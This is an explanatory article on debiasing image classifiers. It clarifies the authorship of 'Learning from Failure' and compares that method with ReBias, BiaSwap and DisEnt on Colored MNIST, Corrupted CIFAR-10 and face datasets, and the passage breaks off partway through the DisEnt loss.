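# Jaegul Choo's group and "Learning from Failure": who wrote it and how their later papers used it

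## Is Jaegul Choo an author of "Learning from Failure"?

Jaegul Choo is not an author of *Learning from Failure* (2020). Five people at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, wrote it: Junhyun Nam, Hyuntak Cha, Sungsoo Ahn, Jaeho Lee and Jinwoo Shin. It is a machine-learning paper about image classifiers that pick up the wrong cue from their training pictures. Its method, LfF, trains one network to be biased on purpose and uses that network's mistakes to train a second, less biased one. Choo, who is also at KAIST as a professor, works on the same problem, and several later papers from Choo's group build on LfF.

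"Learning from Failure" has five authors, and Jaegul Choo is not one of them. The title page places Nam, Ahn and Lee in KAIST's School of Electrical Engineering, Cha in its Graduate School of AI, and Shin in both. The same five names appear in KAIST's repository record, in the record at POSTECH, another Korean university, and in the citation entry beside the paper's official code. ML Anthology's page for Choo lists 94 publications, including five papers on debiasing image classifiers from 2020 to 2024, but not "Learning from Failure". That absence alone would be weak evidence, since the catalogue has errors, such as omitting co-author Juyoung Lee from one of those five papers.

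*Learning from Failure* is one paper that appears under two subtitles, with the same authors and abstract. The subtitle is "De-biasing Classifier from Biased Classifier" on the NeurIPS 2020 poster page, in the referees' reports and in KAIST's record. It is "Training Debiased Classifier from Biased Classifier" in the preprint, the conference proceedings PDF and the code.

Choo has only weak ties to LfF. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020), which Choo co-wrote, gives his address as KAIST's Graduate School of AI, also the school of Cha and Shin. That paper and LfF both acknowledge government grant 2019-0-00075, for KAIST's AI graduate school programme, but a grant of that kind supports a whole school, so sharing it doesn't indicate joint work. In LfF itself, Choo's name appears only in the reference list, as the fourth of five authors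 on the Bahng paper.

Two researchers named Lee are also easy to confuse. Jaeho Lee co-wrote LfF, while Jungsoo Lee is the first author of two papers from Choo's group, including *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021). *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2024), also from Choo's group, cites Jungsoo Lee's work as "Lee et al." and LfF as "Nam et al."

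### Dataset bias and Colored MNIST

All of these papers are about *dataset bias*, a strong correlation in the training data between the class label and a feature that does not define the class. The usual toy example is Colored MNIST, which is based on the MNIST collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Nam and colleagues made it by choosing ten colours at random, pairing each digit with one of them, and tinting nearly all images of that digit in its colour, with slight random variation in shade. If the 3s are mostly green, a network can learn to recognise them by shape or by colour, and colour gives the right answer for almost all the training images.

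Colour is the *bias attribute* here, the correlated feature that does not define the class. Shape is the *intrinsic attribute*, the one that does. (This is the vocabulary of Lee and colleagues; Nam and colleagues say "target attribute" for the second.) A green 3 is a *bias-aligned* sample, because it shows the usual pairing, and a purple 3 is a *bias-conflicting* one. Nam and colleagues also give the condition for a biased dataset as a formula,

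$$H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0,$$

where $y$ is the label and $a_b$ the bias attribute. They do not spell out $H$, and two of the referees asked about it, but the standard reading is conditional entropy: once you know the colour, hardly any uncertainty about the digit remains.

Researchers measure the severity of the bias by the share of bias-conflicting samples in the training set. Nam and colleagues used 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. At 1%, about 600 of the 60,000 training images, or roughly 60 per digit, have an unusual colour. Those images are the network's only direct evidence that a digit can appear without its usual colour.

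A test set split off at random from the same data cannot reveal the problem, because green still indicates a 3 there. The problem shows up on an *unbiased test set*, in which class and bias attribute are uncorrelated. For Colored MNIST, this set contains every combination of the ten digits and ten colours equally often. A classifier that uses only colour gets the ten usual combinations right and the other ninety wrong, so it scores 10%, no better than guessing. Removing the ten usual combinations leaves a *bias-conflicting test set*, on which the same classifier scores zero. The difference between its scores on the two test sets grows as the number of classes shrinks. With two classes, half of a balanced test set is bias-aligned, so a classifier that relies entirely on the bias attribute can still score 50%. Lee and colleagues therefore test only on bias-conflicting images when they classify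 faces as young or old with gender as the bias attribute.

Even a simple bias in the training data can greatly reduce accuracy. Nam and colleagues trained a network without debiasing on data with 1% bias-conflicting samples, and it reached 50.34% accuracy on the unbiased test set. It reached 96.41% when they trained it on digits whose colours carried no information.

### ReBias: an earlier use of a biased model

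The idea of building a biased network to train a better one predates LfF. Hyojin Bahng, Sanghyuk Chun, Sangdoo Yun, Choo and Seong Joon Oh presented their version, ReBias, at ICML in July 2020, five months before LfF was presented at NeurIPS. One of the referees whose reports NeurIPS published mentioned ReBias as prior work of this kind, along with several methods from language processing.

ReBias grew out of the problem that image classifiers rely heavily on local texture, such as the rippled water behind a swan. The obvious remedies need a texture label for each image, but nobody can list all possible textures, let alone label them. It is easy, however, to build a network that can use little except texture. Bahng and colleagues do this by shrinking the *receptive field*, the patch of the image that can influence any one of the network's internal features. In their digit experiments, the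 main model has four convolutional layers with 7×7-pixel filters, and the biased model has the same layout with 1×1 filters. Because these smaller filters handle each pixel on its own and the network then averages over the image, the biased model can register which colours are present and how much of each, but not how they are arranged. For photographs, the main model has a receptive field of 435 pixels and the biased model has one of 43. For video, where the shortcut is the static scene, the biased model processes single frames and so has no access to motion.

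Ideally, such a family of biased models could capture every form of the bias and would carry no information about the intrinsic attribute beyond what the bias reveals. Bahng and colleagues call these the recall and precision conditions, and they concede that real families will not fully meet either.

The main model then has to become different from the biased one while still learning the task. The measure of difference is statistical independence, and the tool is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. For two random variables $U$ and $V$, and two kernels $k$ and $l$ (functions that score how alike two values are),

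$$\mathrm{HSIC}^{k,l}(U,V)=\lVert C^{k,l}_{UV}\rVert_{\mathrm{HS}}^{2}.$$

Here $C$ is the cross-covariance operator, the counterpart of a covariance matrix in the feature spaces that the kernels define, and the Hilbert-Schmidt norm measures its overall size. Ordinary covariance can be zero for variables that depend on each other nonlinearly. With radial basis function kernels, which are common and bell-shaped, HSIC is zero if and only if $U$ and $V$ are independent.

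In practice one estimates it from a batch of images. For every pair of images, score how alike the main model's outputs are, do the same for the biased model, centre both sets of scores, multiply them pair by pair and add up. (The estimator that ReBias uses in training has some further corrections.) The total is large when both models lump the same images together. It enters the training objective as a penalty:

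$$\min_{f}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\max_{g}\big(\mathrm{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g\,\mathcal{L}(g)\big)\Big\}$$

with $f$ the main model, $g$ the biased model, $\mathcal{L}$ the classification loss and both weights set to 1. Training alternates between the two networks. One step makes $f$ better at the task while pushing it away from $g$. The next makes $g$ better at the same task, within the limits of its architecture, while pulling it back towards $f$, so that $f$ has to keep moving.

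This should help because if $g$ represents two green images similarly, $f$ can lower the penalty by representing them differently, which requires a cue other than green. Bahng and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed inputs, $f$ and $g$ are independent exactly when they use orthogonal directions in the input. For ordinary nonlinear networks, they offer the pairwise argument and experiments, and acknowledge that the theory is missing. When colour nearly determines the digit, two models that both classify the digit correctly cannot be fully independent, so the HSIC term can only push $f$ towards independence from $g$.

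### How well ReBias held up

The main test was Biased MNIST, which is similar to Colored MNIST but colours the background instead of the digit. A parameter $\rho$ sets the probability that an image gets its digit's usual colour, so $\rho=0.999$ leaves about one bias-conflicting image in a thousand. At that level, the plain network relied almost entirely on colour and scored 10.4% on the unbiased test set, while ReBias scored 22.7%. At 0.997, ReBias raised the score from 33.4% to 64.2%. The single-pixel network scored 10% throughout, as expected of a model that uses only colour.

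Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran the experiment with the original code and then tested weaker correlations that Bahng and colleagues had not tried. The figures below are percentage accuracies on the unbiased test set, each averaged over three runs.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Plain, Bahng and colleagues | ReBias, Bahng and colleagues | Plain, Chakraborty and Das | ReBias, Chakraborty and Das |
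|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4 | 22.7 | 10.17 | 21.11 |
| 0.997 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 48.55 | 61.99 |
| 0.995 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 73.04 | 75.79 |
| 0.990 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 88.05 | 87.61 |
| 0.980 | – | – | 93.60 | 93.48 |
| 0.950 | – | – | 96.87 | 96.54 |
| 0.900 | – | – | 98.09 | 97.90 |
| 0.850 | – | – | 98.41 | 98.24 |

ReBias's advantage is gone by 0.990, in both the rerun and the original results. From that point on, the plain network stays ahead, though its lead in the rerun is less than half a point and is better read as a tie. On this dataset, one unusual background in a hundred seems to be enough for a plain network to learn the shapes, which leaves little to correct. Chakraborty and Das themselves suspect that the task is too easy.

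They also describe their results as within 1% of the originals, which is generous. At 0.997, their plain network scored 15 points higher than the original one, which cuts ReBias's lead from about 31 points to 13. The original figure was already uncertain, with a standard error of 12.1 points over three runs. The results changed even more for RUBi, a rival method that uses a biased model to reweight the main model's outputs. At 0.995, RUBi originally beat ReBias by 90.4% to 76.0%, but it reached only 65.81% in the rerun. So ReBias's gain at the two strongest correlations looks real, but the size of the gain at 0.997 and the ranking against RUBi are uncertain.

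These percentages don't apply to Colored MNIST. When 1% of the images are bias-conflicting, a plain network scores 89.1% on Biased MNIST and 50.34% on Nam and colleagues' Colored MNIST. The colour is in a different place in each dataset, and the networks also differ.

The evidence for ReBias is weaker on photographs. Bahng and colleagues used nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and grouped the images by texture to approximate an unbiased test. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.5%, a gain no larger than the standard error of the ReBias figure. The gain on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify, is more persuasive, from 24.9% to 29.6%. In the video experiment, where the test clips showed a mime performing actions without the usual props or scenery, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.4%.

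Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet result. Their ReBias training broke down after the first pass through the data every time. Their graphics card had room for batches of only 16 images where the original used 128, and the ReBias authors confirmed to them that HSIC needs large batches. This makes sense because HSIC is computed from pairs of images, and 16 images give 120 pairs while 128 give 8,128. Adding up gradients over several small batches did not help, presumably because images in different batches never get compared. But batch size may not be the only cause, since their biased network, which they trained without any HSIC term, also ended at 0% on the texture-balanced test. The failed run is stronger evidence that the method is hard to train on modest hardware than that the published gain is not real.

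ReBias also has a more basic limit in its design. As Chakraborty and Das point out, a small receptive field isolates texture and colour, but it doesn't help if the misleading cue is a shape or an object in the background. ReBias needs no label for the bias in each image, but somebody has to decide beforehand what kind of bias to look for and then find an architecture that captures little else. In Choo's later papers, Lee and colleagues and Park and colleagues both class ReBias with the methods that fix a bias type in advance, and LfF with those that do not. For the young and old faces, it is hard to think of a filter size that would let a network detect a person's gender but not their age. LfF doesn't restrict its biased model in this way, and relies instead on the bias being easier to learn than the class itself.

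## How does "Learning from Failure" use a biased model?

LfF trains two networks side by side on the same images. The biased one has a loss function that strengthens whatever it learns first, which on many biased datasets is the bias attribute. The other gives extra weight to images that are hard for the biased network. This only makes sense if networks learn the bias first, so Nam and colleagues begin by checking whether they do.

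### Which attribute a network learns first

"Learning from Failure" used Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting samples to test each attribute as the target, with the other as the bias. When the network had to name the digit, the correlation between digit and colour lowered its accuracy on the unbiased test set by almost half. When it had to name the colour, accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.97%. The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength alone can't explain the loss of accuracy.

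The same thing happened on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each of ten kinds of object usually appears with its own visual defect, such as fog or pixelation. With 1% bias-conflicting samples, accuracy at naming the object fell from 80.00% to 22.72%, while accuracy at naming the defect fell only from 99.62% to 98.34%.

Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if it lowers accuracy on the unbiased test set and *benign* if it does not. They argue that a bias is malignant when it is easier to learn than the target. This argument is close to circular on its own, because the drop in accuracy is also the evidence that colour is easier to learn. The training curves are better evidence. When the bias is malignant, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly falls to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rises at first and falls only once the aligned images are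 nearly fitted. So for a while the network gets worse at purple 3s because it is getting better at colours. When the bias is benign, the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

They also varied how easy the bias attribute was to learn. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, a plain network scored 35.37% with the mildest defects and 22.72% with the most severe. That fits the explanation, although a severe defect also makes the object harder to see. On Colored MNIST, changing how much the shades varied made almost no difference.

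### A loss that favours easy images

A plain network makes a poor biased model, because it learns some of the digit shapes too. On the bias-conflicting test set, where a network that used only colour would score zero, the plain network scored 44.83%. Nam and colleagues therefore replaced its loss function. The standard one is cross-entropy (CE), minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the network gives to the labelled class. Their replacement, generalized cross-entropy (GCE), comes from Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*:

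$$\mathrm{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes CE. At $q=1$ it is simply $1-p$, which is half the mean absolute error.

Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a loss that copes with wrong labels. CE puts the most emphasis on images where the network disagrees with the label, which is useful if the label is right and harmful if it is wrong. Mean absolute error drops that emphasis, but it trains very slowly. On CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes, it peaked at 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through correctly labelled data, while CE reached 39.92% after seven. GCE is a compromise between the two, and its gradient makes clear how it works:

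$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Each image has the same gradient as under CE, scaled down by $p^q$. The less probability the network gives to the label, the more the gradient shrinks.

LfF uses $q=0.7$. Suppose the biased network gives the correct class a probability $p$ of 0.9 for a green 3 and 0.01 for a purple 3. The CE gradient on the correct class's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) has size $1-p$, which is 0.10 for the green 3 and about ten times as large, 0.99, for the purple 3. Multiplying these by $p^{0.7}$ gives about 0.093 and 0.039, so the green 3 now has a gradient more than twice as large as the purple 3's.

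The gap matters most later in training. Suppose there are 99 green 3s for every purple one, and the network now gives the green ones a 99.9% probability of being 3s. Under CE, the purple 3 has ten times as much influence on training as all 99 green ones together, which strongly pushes the network to start learning shapes. Under GCE, the green 3s together still have about two and a half times as much influence as the purple one. If the network's confidence in the green 3s kept rising, the purple 3 would eventually have more influence under GCE too, so GCE delays the learning of shapes but does not rule it out.

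### From mistakes to weights

The second network, the debiased model, trains with ordinary CE, but each image has a weight that Nam and colleagues call the *relative difficulty score*:

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}.$$

Here $\ell_B$ is the biased model's CE loss on the image and $\ell_D$ is the debiased model's. At the start neither has learned anything, so every weight is close to one half. Take the same two images again, and suppose the debiased model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on both, a CE loss of 0.693. The biased model's losses are 0.105 on the green 3 and 4.605 on the purple one. The weights are then

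$$\frac{0.105}{0.105+0.693}\approx 0.13 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4.605}{4.605+0.693}\approx 0.87.$$

Oddly, an image's weight rises as the debiased model gets better at it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that this does no harm, because the weight multiplies a loss that is shrinking at the same time. The weighted loss also can't exceed the biased model's loss on the same image, so the green 3 can't contribute more than 0.105 however badly the debiased model does on it.

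A weight of 0.13 is too high when there are 99 green 3s for every purple one, because together they outweigh it by about 15 to 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the purple 3 outweighs the green ones only when the biased model gives the green 3s a probability above about 99.4%. So LfF needs a biased model that predicts the correct labels of aligned images with probability close to 1 but still gets the others wrong.

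Training repeats the same few steps:

1. Draw a batch of 256 images.
2. Update the biased model with GCE.
3. Compute the weights from the two models' CE losses.
4. Update the debiased model with the weighted CE loss.

The biased model affects the debiased model's training but not the reverse, whereas in ReBias each network's training depends on the other. A single loss value can be erratic, so Nam and colleagues compute the weights from an exponential moving average of the losses with a decay of 0.7. Under the usual convention, 70% of each new average comes from the old average and 30% from the latest loss. Only the debiased model is meant to be used after training.

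### Results on digits and objects

The table gives percentage accuracies on the unbiased test set, averaged over three runs. Group DRO is a rival method that needs a bias label for every training image. It divides the images into groups by class and bias attribute, and minimises the loss on the worst-performing group.

| Bias-conflicting share | Colored MNIST, plain | Colored MNIST, LfF | Colored MNIST, Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10, plain | Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Group DRO |
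|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.63 | 85.39 | 84.50 | 45.24 | 59.95 | 53.15 |
| 2% | 62.29 | 80.48 | 76.30 | 30.21 | 49.43 | 40.19 |
| 1% | 50.34 | 74.01 | 71.33 | 22.72 | 41.37 | 32.11 |
| 0.5% | 35.34 | 63.39 | 59.67 | 17.93 | 31.66 | 29.26 |

LfF has the highest accuracy in every row without using bias labels, though Group DRO matches it at 0.5% on a second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with other defects. Still, at 1%, LfF recovers only about half of the accuracy lost to bias on Colored MNIST and about a third on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

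The gain depends on GCE. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with CE instead, the debiased model's accuracy on Colored MNIST at 1% fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, no better than the 50.34% from plain training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it fell from 41.37% to 25.15%. A biased model that has learned some digit shapes has a lower loss on purple 3s, so those images get less weight when the debiased model is trained. The gain depends just as much on the weighting. With GCE but RUBi's way of combining two networks in place of the weights, accuracy on Colored MNIST was only 52.41%.

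LfF lowers accuracy on bias-aligned images. One of Nam and colleagues' referees noticed in the learning curves that the debiased model reached only about 60% on the aligned images of Corrupted CIFAR-10, and asked whether this was a trade-off. The published averages are consistent with that. The unbiased test set has one aligned image for every nine conflicting ones, so the averages imply an accuracy on aligned images of about 58% for LfF, against 99% for the plain network. On Colored MNIST it is about 72% against almost 100%.

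Some of that loss is intended, since the plain network got its near-perfect score by relying on colour. But a network trained on digits with uninformative colours reaches 96.41%, so a debiased model at 72% has not learned the shapes well. LfF makes the classifier worse if future images will have the same correlation as the training images.

### Results on faces and actions

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Nam and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair, with gender as the bias attribute. They used the correlation already present in the collection instead of setting the share of bias-conflicting images themselves. On the unbiased measure, which averages accuracy over the four combinations of hair colour and gender, the plain network scored 70.25%, LfF 84.24% and Group DRO 85.43%. On the bias-conflicting combinations alone, the scores were 52.52%,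 81.24% and 83.40%. Group DRO uses a gender label for every face, so coming within about two points of it is probably LfF's most impressive result.

With heavy make-up as the target, the gains were smaller. LfF raised the unbiased score from 62.00% to 66.20%, ahead of Group DRO's 64.88%. On the bias-conflicting combinations, though, LfF reached 45.48% and Group DRO 50.24%, so neither did clearly better than chance. Nam and colleagues explain that Group DRO is designed to improve accuracy on the worst group, not the average. The scores are consistent with this, as they imply that Group DRO lost about 11 points on the aligned combinations and LfF about 3.

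The paper also introduced a dataset of its own, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), with 1,941 training images and 654 test images. It covers six actions, each with a typical setting:

- climbing on a rock wall
- diving underwater
- fishing at the water's surface
- racing on a paved track
- throwing on a playing field
- pole vaulting against the sky

Crowd workers sorted the images by answering yes/no questions about the action and the place. Images with the typical setting went into the training set, and images without it into the test set.

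On BAR, the plain network scored 51.85%, ReBias 59.74% and LfF 62.98%. LfF led ReBias by about three points, but its result has an uncertainty of 2.76 points over three runs, so the ranking is not secure. ReBias also scored higher than LfF on diving.

BAR is also an awkward test of LfF because Nam and colleagues state that LfF assumes some bias-conflicting samples in the training data, and BAR's training set has none by design, apart from sorting mistakes. LfF's gain on BAR must come from something other than clear bias-conflicting samples, perhaps from giving more weight to images whose setting is only faintly visible. They attribute the gain to LfF making the network train on relatively hard images.

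### What the referees objected to

The abstract of the first preprint version contrasted LfF with methods that use "domain-specific knowledge" or bias labels, and described its own task as "a more challenging setting where such information is unavailable". The sharpest objection came from one of Nam and colleagues' referees, who strongly disagreed with this description. LfF assumes that whatever a network learns quickly is unwanted, but whether that is true depends on the task. Somebody who wants a colour classifier does not want colour treated as the bias. To use LfF properly, one has to know that colour is unwanted and that a network learns it before the digit. The referee considered this the kind of domain knowledge the paper was criticising.

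Nam and colleagues changed the wording. In the revised abstract, which also appears on the conference page, they write that they use "a cheaper, yet generic form of human knowledge". The body of the paper now describes this as yes/no knowledge of whether the bias in the dataset follows their observations. The referee was satisfied, provided the final version explained this fairly. Another referee lowered their score to 7, citing the claims about supervision in particular, but still recommended acceptance.

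The revised description is accurate, but LfF still relies on the same assumption. Mucsányi and colleagues, including ReBias co-author Seong Joon Oh, write that the assumption holds in some cases but not others, and that only people can decide what counts as a bias. They expect LfF to fail on Colored MNIST if the task is to identify colour, though they report no measurements. How badly it would fail is hard to guess, because a biased model that used colour would be right about nearly every image, leaving the second network few mistakes to learn from. A more worrying case is a legitimate cue that is quick to learn but doesn't work for every image, because LfF would then push the second network away from something useful.

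The same referee asked how Nam and colleagues had chosen their settings. Every test in the paper uses a bias that somebody had already identified, so any tuning against those tests would indirectly use knowledge of the bias. The submission did not state the value of $q$. According to the final appendix, they took 0.7 from Zhang and Sabuncu, who had chosen it as a compromise between fast training and robustness to wrong labels. That removes the suspicion that $q$ was tuned on the tests, but a user without bias-conflicting test images still can't tell whether LfF has improved the classifier.

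The same referee had objected that the submission did not discuss ReBias or similar methods, such as RUBi and LearnedMixin. The final paper mostly resolves this with a passage on these methods, the RUBi experiment and the ReBias comparison on BAR. The referee would also have liked a comparison with LearnedMixin, because its rule for combining the models is much simpler, but the paper has none. In the meta-review explaining the acceptance, Nam and colleagues' method is called "the first successful unsupervised method" for correcting such biases, which is a little generous, since ReBias needs no bias labels either.

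Another referee found GCE poorly motivated, because Zhang and Sabuncu designed it to stop a network from overfitting, whereas a biased model seems to need more overfitting, at least to the bias. But to a network that uses only colour, a purple 3 with the label "3" looks exactly like a mislabelled image, so a loss that gives less weight to mislabelled images will also give less weight to the purple 3. The referee suggested focal loss instead, but it would have the opposite effect because it gives more weight to hard images.

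The referee's other suggestion, to stop training the biased model before it learns the hard images, still stands. Mucsányi and colleagues mention a similar, simpler baseline, which trains the biased model with ordinary CE for one or two passes. The GCE experiment doesn't show whether GCE is better than stopping early, because it compares GCE with a CE model that kept on training. It is good evidence that LfF needs a strongly biased model, but weaker evidence that GCE is the best way to get one. Choo's group later found that GCE often leaves the model not biased enough.

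Nam and colleagues' referees also raised two questions that the final paper doesn't test directly. They asked what happens when a dataset has several biases at once, since every controlled test has a single pair of attributes, and what LfF does to data with no bias. Without bias, the biased model's mistakes would mostly be on images that are mislabeled or difficult for ordinary reasons. The relative difficulty score can't distinguish a wrong label from a purple 3, so the debiased model would give extra weight to both.

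## How did Choo's group use the biased model to create new training examples?

LfF can give a purple 3 more weight in training, but it can't create new ones. In 2021 Choo's group published two methods meant to do that. BiaSwap generates new images, and DisEnt recombines the features that a network extracts from existing images. Both start with a biased model trained much as in LfF.

Kim, Lee and Choo described the image method in *BiaSwap*, presented in 2021 at ICCV, a computer vision conference. All three also worked on DisEnt, which Lee and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later that year. Eungyeup Kim and Jungsoo Lee contributed equally to DisEnt and tossed a coin to decide the order of their names.

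### Too few examples to learn from

Lee and colleagues attribute LfF's limits to the scarcity of bias-conflicting samples. At the 1% setting, their version of Colored MNIST has 55,000 training images, of which 491 are bias-conflicting, or about 49 per digit. A network that gives those images a lot of weight can memorise them. If most of the oddly coloured 3s have thick strokes, for example, it may still misclassify one with thin strokes.

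They tested this by separately varying the number of different bias-conflicting images in the training data and how often those images appeared. Each training batch held 256 images. In one run, 128 of these were bias-conflicting, drawn from the 491 in the 1% dataset. In another, only two were bias-conflicting, but they came from the 2,449 in the 5% dataset. The second network scored 77.97% on the unbiased test set, compared with 67.19% for the first. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the second scored 36.66% and the first 33.08%. Drawing 128 per batch from the larger pool worked best, scoring 83.77% and 46.99% on the same two tests.

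So training on a larger set of bias-conflicting images mattered more than repeating the same ones more often. Lee and colleagues call this *diversity*, though the experiment doesn't separate variety from number, since the larger pool has about five times as many images. The experiment also used bias labels to fill the batches, which LfF does without. In the same paper, LfF scored 33.07% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1%, almost the same as the 33.08% from oversampling with known labels, so better detection of the bias-conflicting images would probably not have helped LfF much there.

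Kim and colleagues think the same shortage also explains LfF's low accuracy on bias-aligned images. They suspect that LfF focuses so heavily on a few bias-conflicting images that the network never properly learns the rest.

### BiaSwap: swapping the bias between images

BiaSwap uses LfF's observation that networks learn the bias early, and it trains a biased classifier with GCE "in a similar manner to Nam et al.", again with $q = 0.7$. It cites LfF for both. It does not use LfF's relative difficulty score, and it trains the biased classifier to completion before doing anything else, whereas LfF trains both networks together.

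The new part begins with sorting the training images into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting ones (Kim and colleagues say "bias-guiding" and "bias-contrary"). Each image gets a bias score,

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\big|\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y=y]-p_{\max}\,\big|,$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the biased classifier predicts, $y$ is the label and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the predicted class. The first term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose most 3s are green and most 8s are purple:

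- The classifier labels a green 3 as a 3 with probability 0.98. The score is $|1-0.98|=0.02$.
- It labels a purple 3 as an 8 with probability 0.95. The score is $|0-0.95|=0.95$.
- It labels another purple 3 correctly, but with probability 0.55. The score is $|1-0.55|=0.45$.

Any image that scores above the training set's mean counts as bias-conflicting. This works well because a biased dataset has many scores near zero and a few large ones. For example, if 99 images score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, the mean is 0.029, so only the image scoring 0.95 counts as bias-conflicting.

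The split is less clean on real data. The mean on their face dataset was 0.008, so the method marks a face as bias-conflicting if the classifier's confidence in the correct label is below 99.2%. Kim and colleagues compared the inferred labels with the true ones using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two groups. With 99% of training images bias-aligned, the score was 94.74% on Colored MNIST, 66.13% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 67.70% on faces. The supplement to *BiaSwap* explains that they ran this check on the unbiased test set, where bias-conflicting images are common. Such images are so rare in the training set that even a modest rate of false alarms could leave the "bias-conflicting" group with mostly bias-aligned images.

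Kim and colleagues next paired a bias-aligned image with a bias-conflicting one and moved the bias attribute from the second to the first. To do this, they adapted the swapping autoencoder, an existing network that encodes an image as a content code and a style code. Decoding one image's content with another's style produces a new image. During training, a discriminator network compares small patches of the new image with patches of the style image, and the autoencoder learns to make them match.

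The original design picks those patches at random, so the overall style carries over. BiaSwap picks them with a *class activation map*, which shows where in the image a classifier found the evidence for its answer. For class $c$, the importance of position $(u,v)$ is

$$I_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(u,v),$$

where $f_k(u,v)$ is the output of channel $k$ in the last convolutional layer at that position and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that channel for the class. A softmax turns these values into sampling probabilities. Since the classifier is biased, the important positions should be the ones that show the bias attribute, and those are the patches the autoencoder most often has to match. In one of the published examples, a young woman wearing sunglasses becomes a young man, still smiling and still wearing them. (For Colored MNIST, Kim and colleagues report a biased classifier without convolutional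 layers, and they don't explain how they obtained a map from it.)

The debiased model then trains with ordinary CE on the original and the new images together, without any weights.

### The BFFHQ faces and BiaSwap's results

Kim and colleagues also introduced the face dataset BFFHQ (gender-biased FFHQ), which they built from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits. The task is to tell young people (aged 10–29) from old ones (aged 40–59). Gender is the bias attribute, because nearly all the young people in the 19,200 training images are women and nearly all the old ones are men. Kim and colleagues report that 1% of these images are bias-conflicting, but Lee and colleagues, who say they use the same dataset, count 96, or 0.5%.

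*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) includes experiments on image generators trained on BFFHQ, and Seo, Park and colleagues used the dataset in *BiasEdit* (2026) to compare debiasing methods. They object that earlier papers often reported accuracy only on the bias-conflicting faces. BiaSwap's results, in percentages, show why that matters. Bias-conflicting examples make up 0.5% of the first two datasets and, by Kim and colleagues' count, 1% of BFFHQ.

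| Test images | Plain | ReBias | LfF | BiaSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | 32.67 | 62.82 | 61.61 | 85.76 |
| Colored MNIST, bias-aligned | 99.44 | 99.90 | 72.85 | 98.49 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, unbiased | 23.12 | 20.49 | 27.10 | 29.11 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, bias-aligned | 98.56 | 99.29 | 80.90 | 96.82 |
| BFFHQ, bias-conflicting | 51.03 | 53.66 | 55.61 | 58.87 |
| BFFHQ, bias-aligned | 98.60 | 98.09 | 59.85 | 99.13 |

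LfF is about five points more accurate than the plain network on the bias-conflicting faces but almost 39 points less accurate on the bias-aligned ones. On an even mix of the two, LfF would score about 58%, the plain network 75% and BiaSwap 79%. BiaSwap's accuracy on the bias-conflicting faces is still low, though, since guessing gets half of them right.

BiaSwap's 24-point lead over LfF on Colored MNIST is its most impressive result, but it is an exception. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the two methods are level when 2% of samples are bias-conflicting, and LfF is slightly ahead at 5%. Kim and colleagues give no error margins. BiaSwap's score on Colored MNIST fell from 85.76% with 0.5% bias-conflicting samples to 83.74% with 1%, although the second setting should be easier, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. ReBias outperforms BiaSwap on Colored MNIST from 1% upwards, but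 it used a convolutional network there, while the other methods used a simpler fully connected one.

The supplement to *BiaSwap* also reports accuracy without each new component. Replacing the activation map with random patches lowered accuracy by about two points on Colored MNIST and nearly eight on BFFHQ. Removing the separation into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images lowered it far more, from 86.03% to 43.04% on Colored MNIST and from 58.87% to 45.0% on BFFHQ, because most pairs then consist of two bias-aligned images, and swapping between those produces another bias-aligned image. BiaSwap therefore depends heavily on the biased classifier, the component it shares with LfF.

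### DisEnt: swapping features instead of pixels

DisEnt doesn't use an image generator. It also keeps more of LfF, using GCE to train the biased model and the relative difficulty score to train the other one, again citing LfF. Lee and colleagues also built their code on LfF's.

Their main change is to the networks. An intrinsic encoder $E_i$ turns each image into a list of numbers $z_i$, which should describe the digit's shape, and a bias encoder $E_b$ turns it into $z_b$, which should describe the colour. DisEnt joins the two lists into $z=[z_i;z_b]$ and gives the result to two linear classifiers, $C_i$ and $C_b$. The first loss is

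$$L_{\text{dis}}=W\,\mathrm{CE}(C_i(z),y)+\lambda_{\text{dis}}\,\mathrm{GCE}(C_b(z),y),$$

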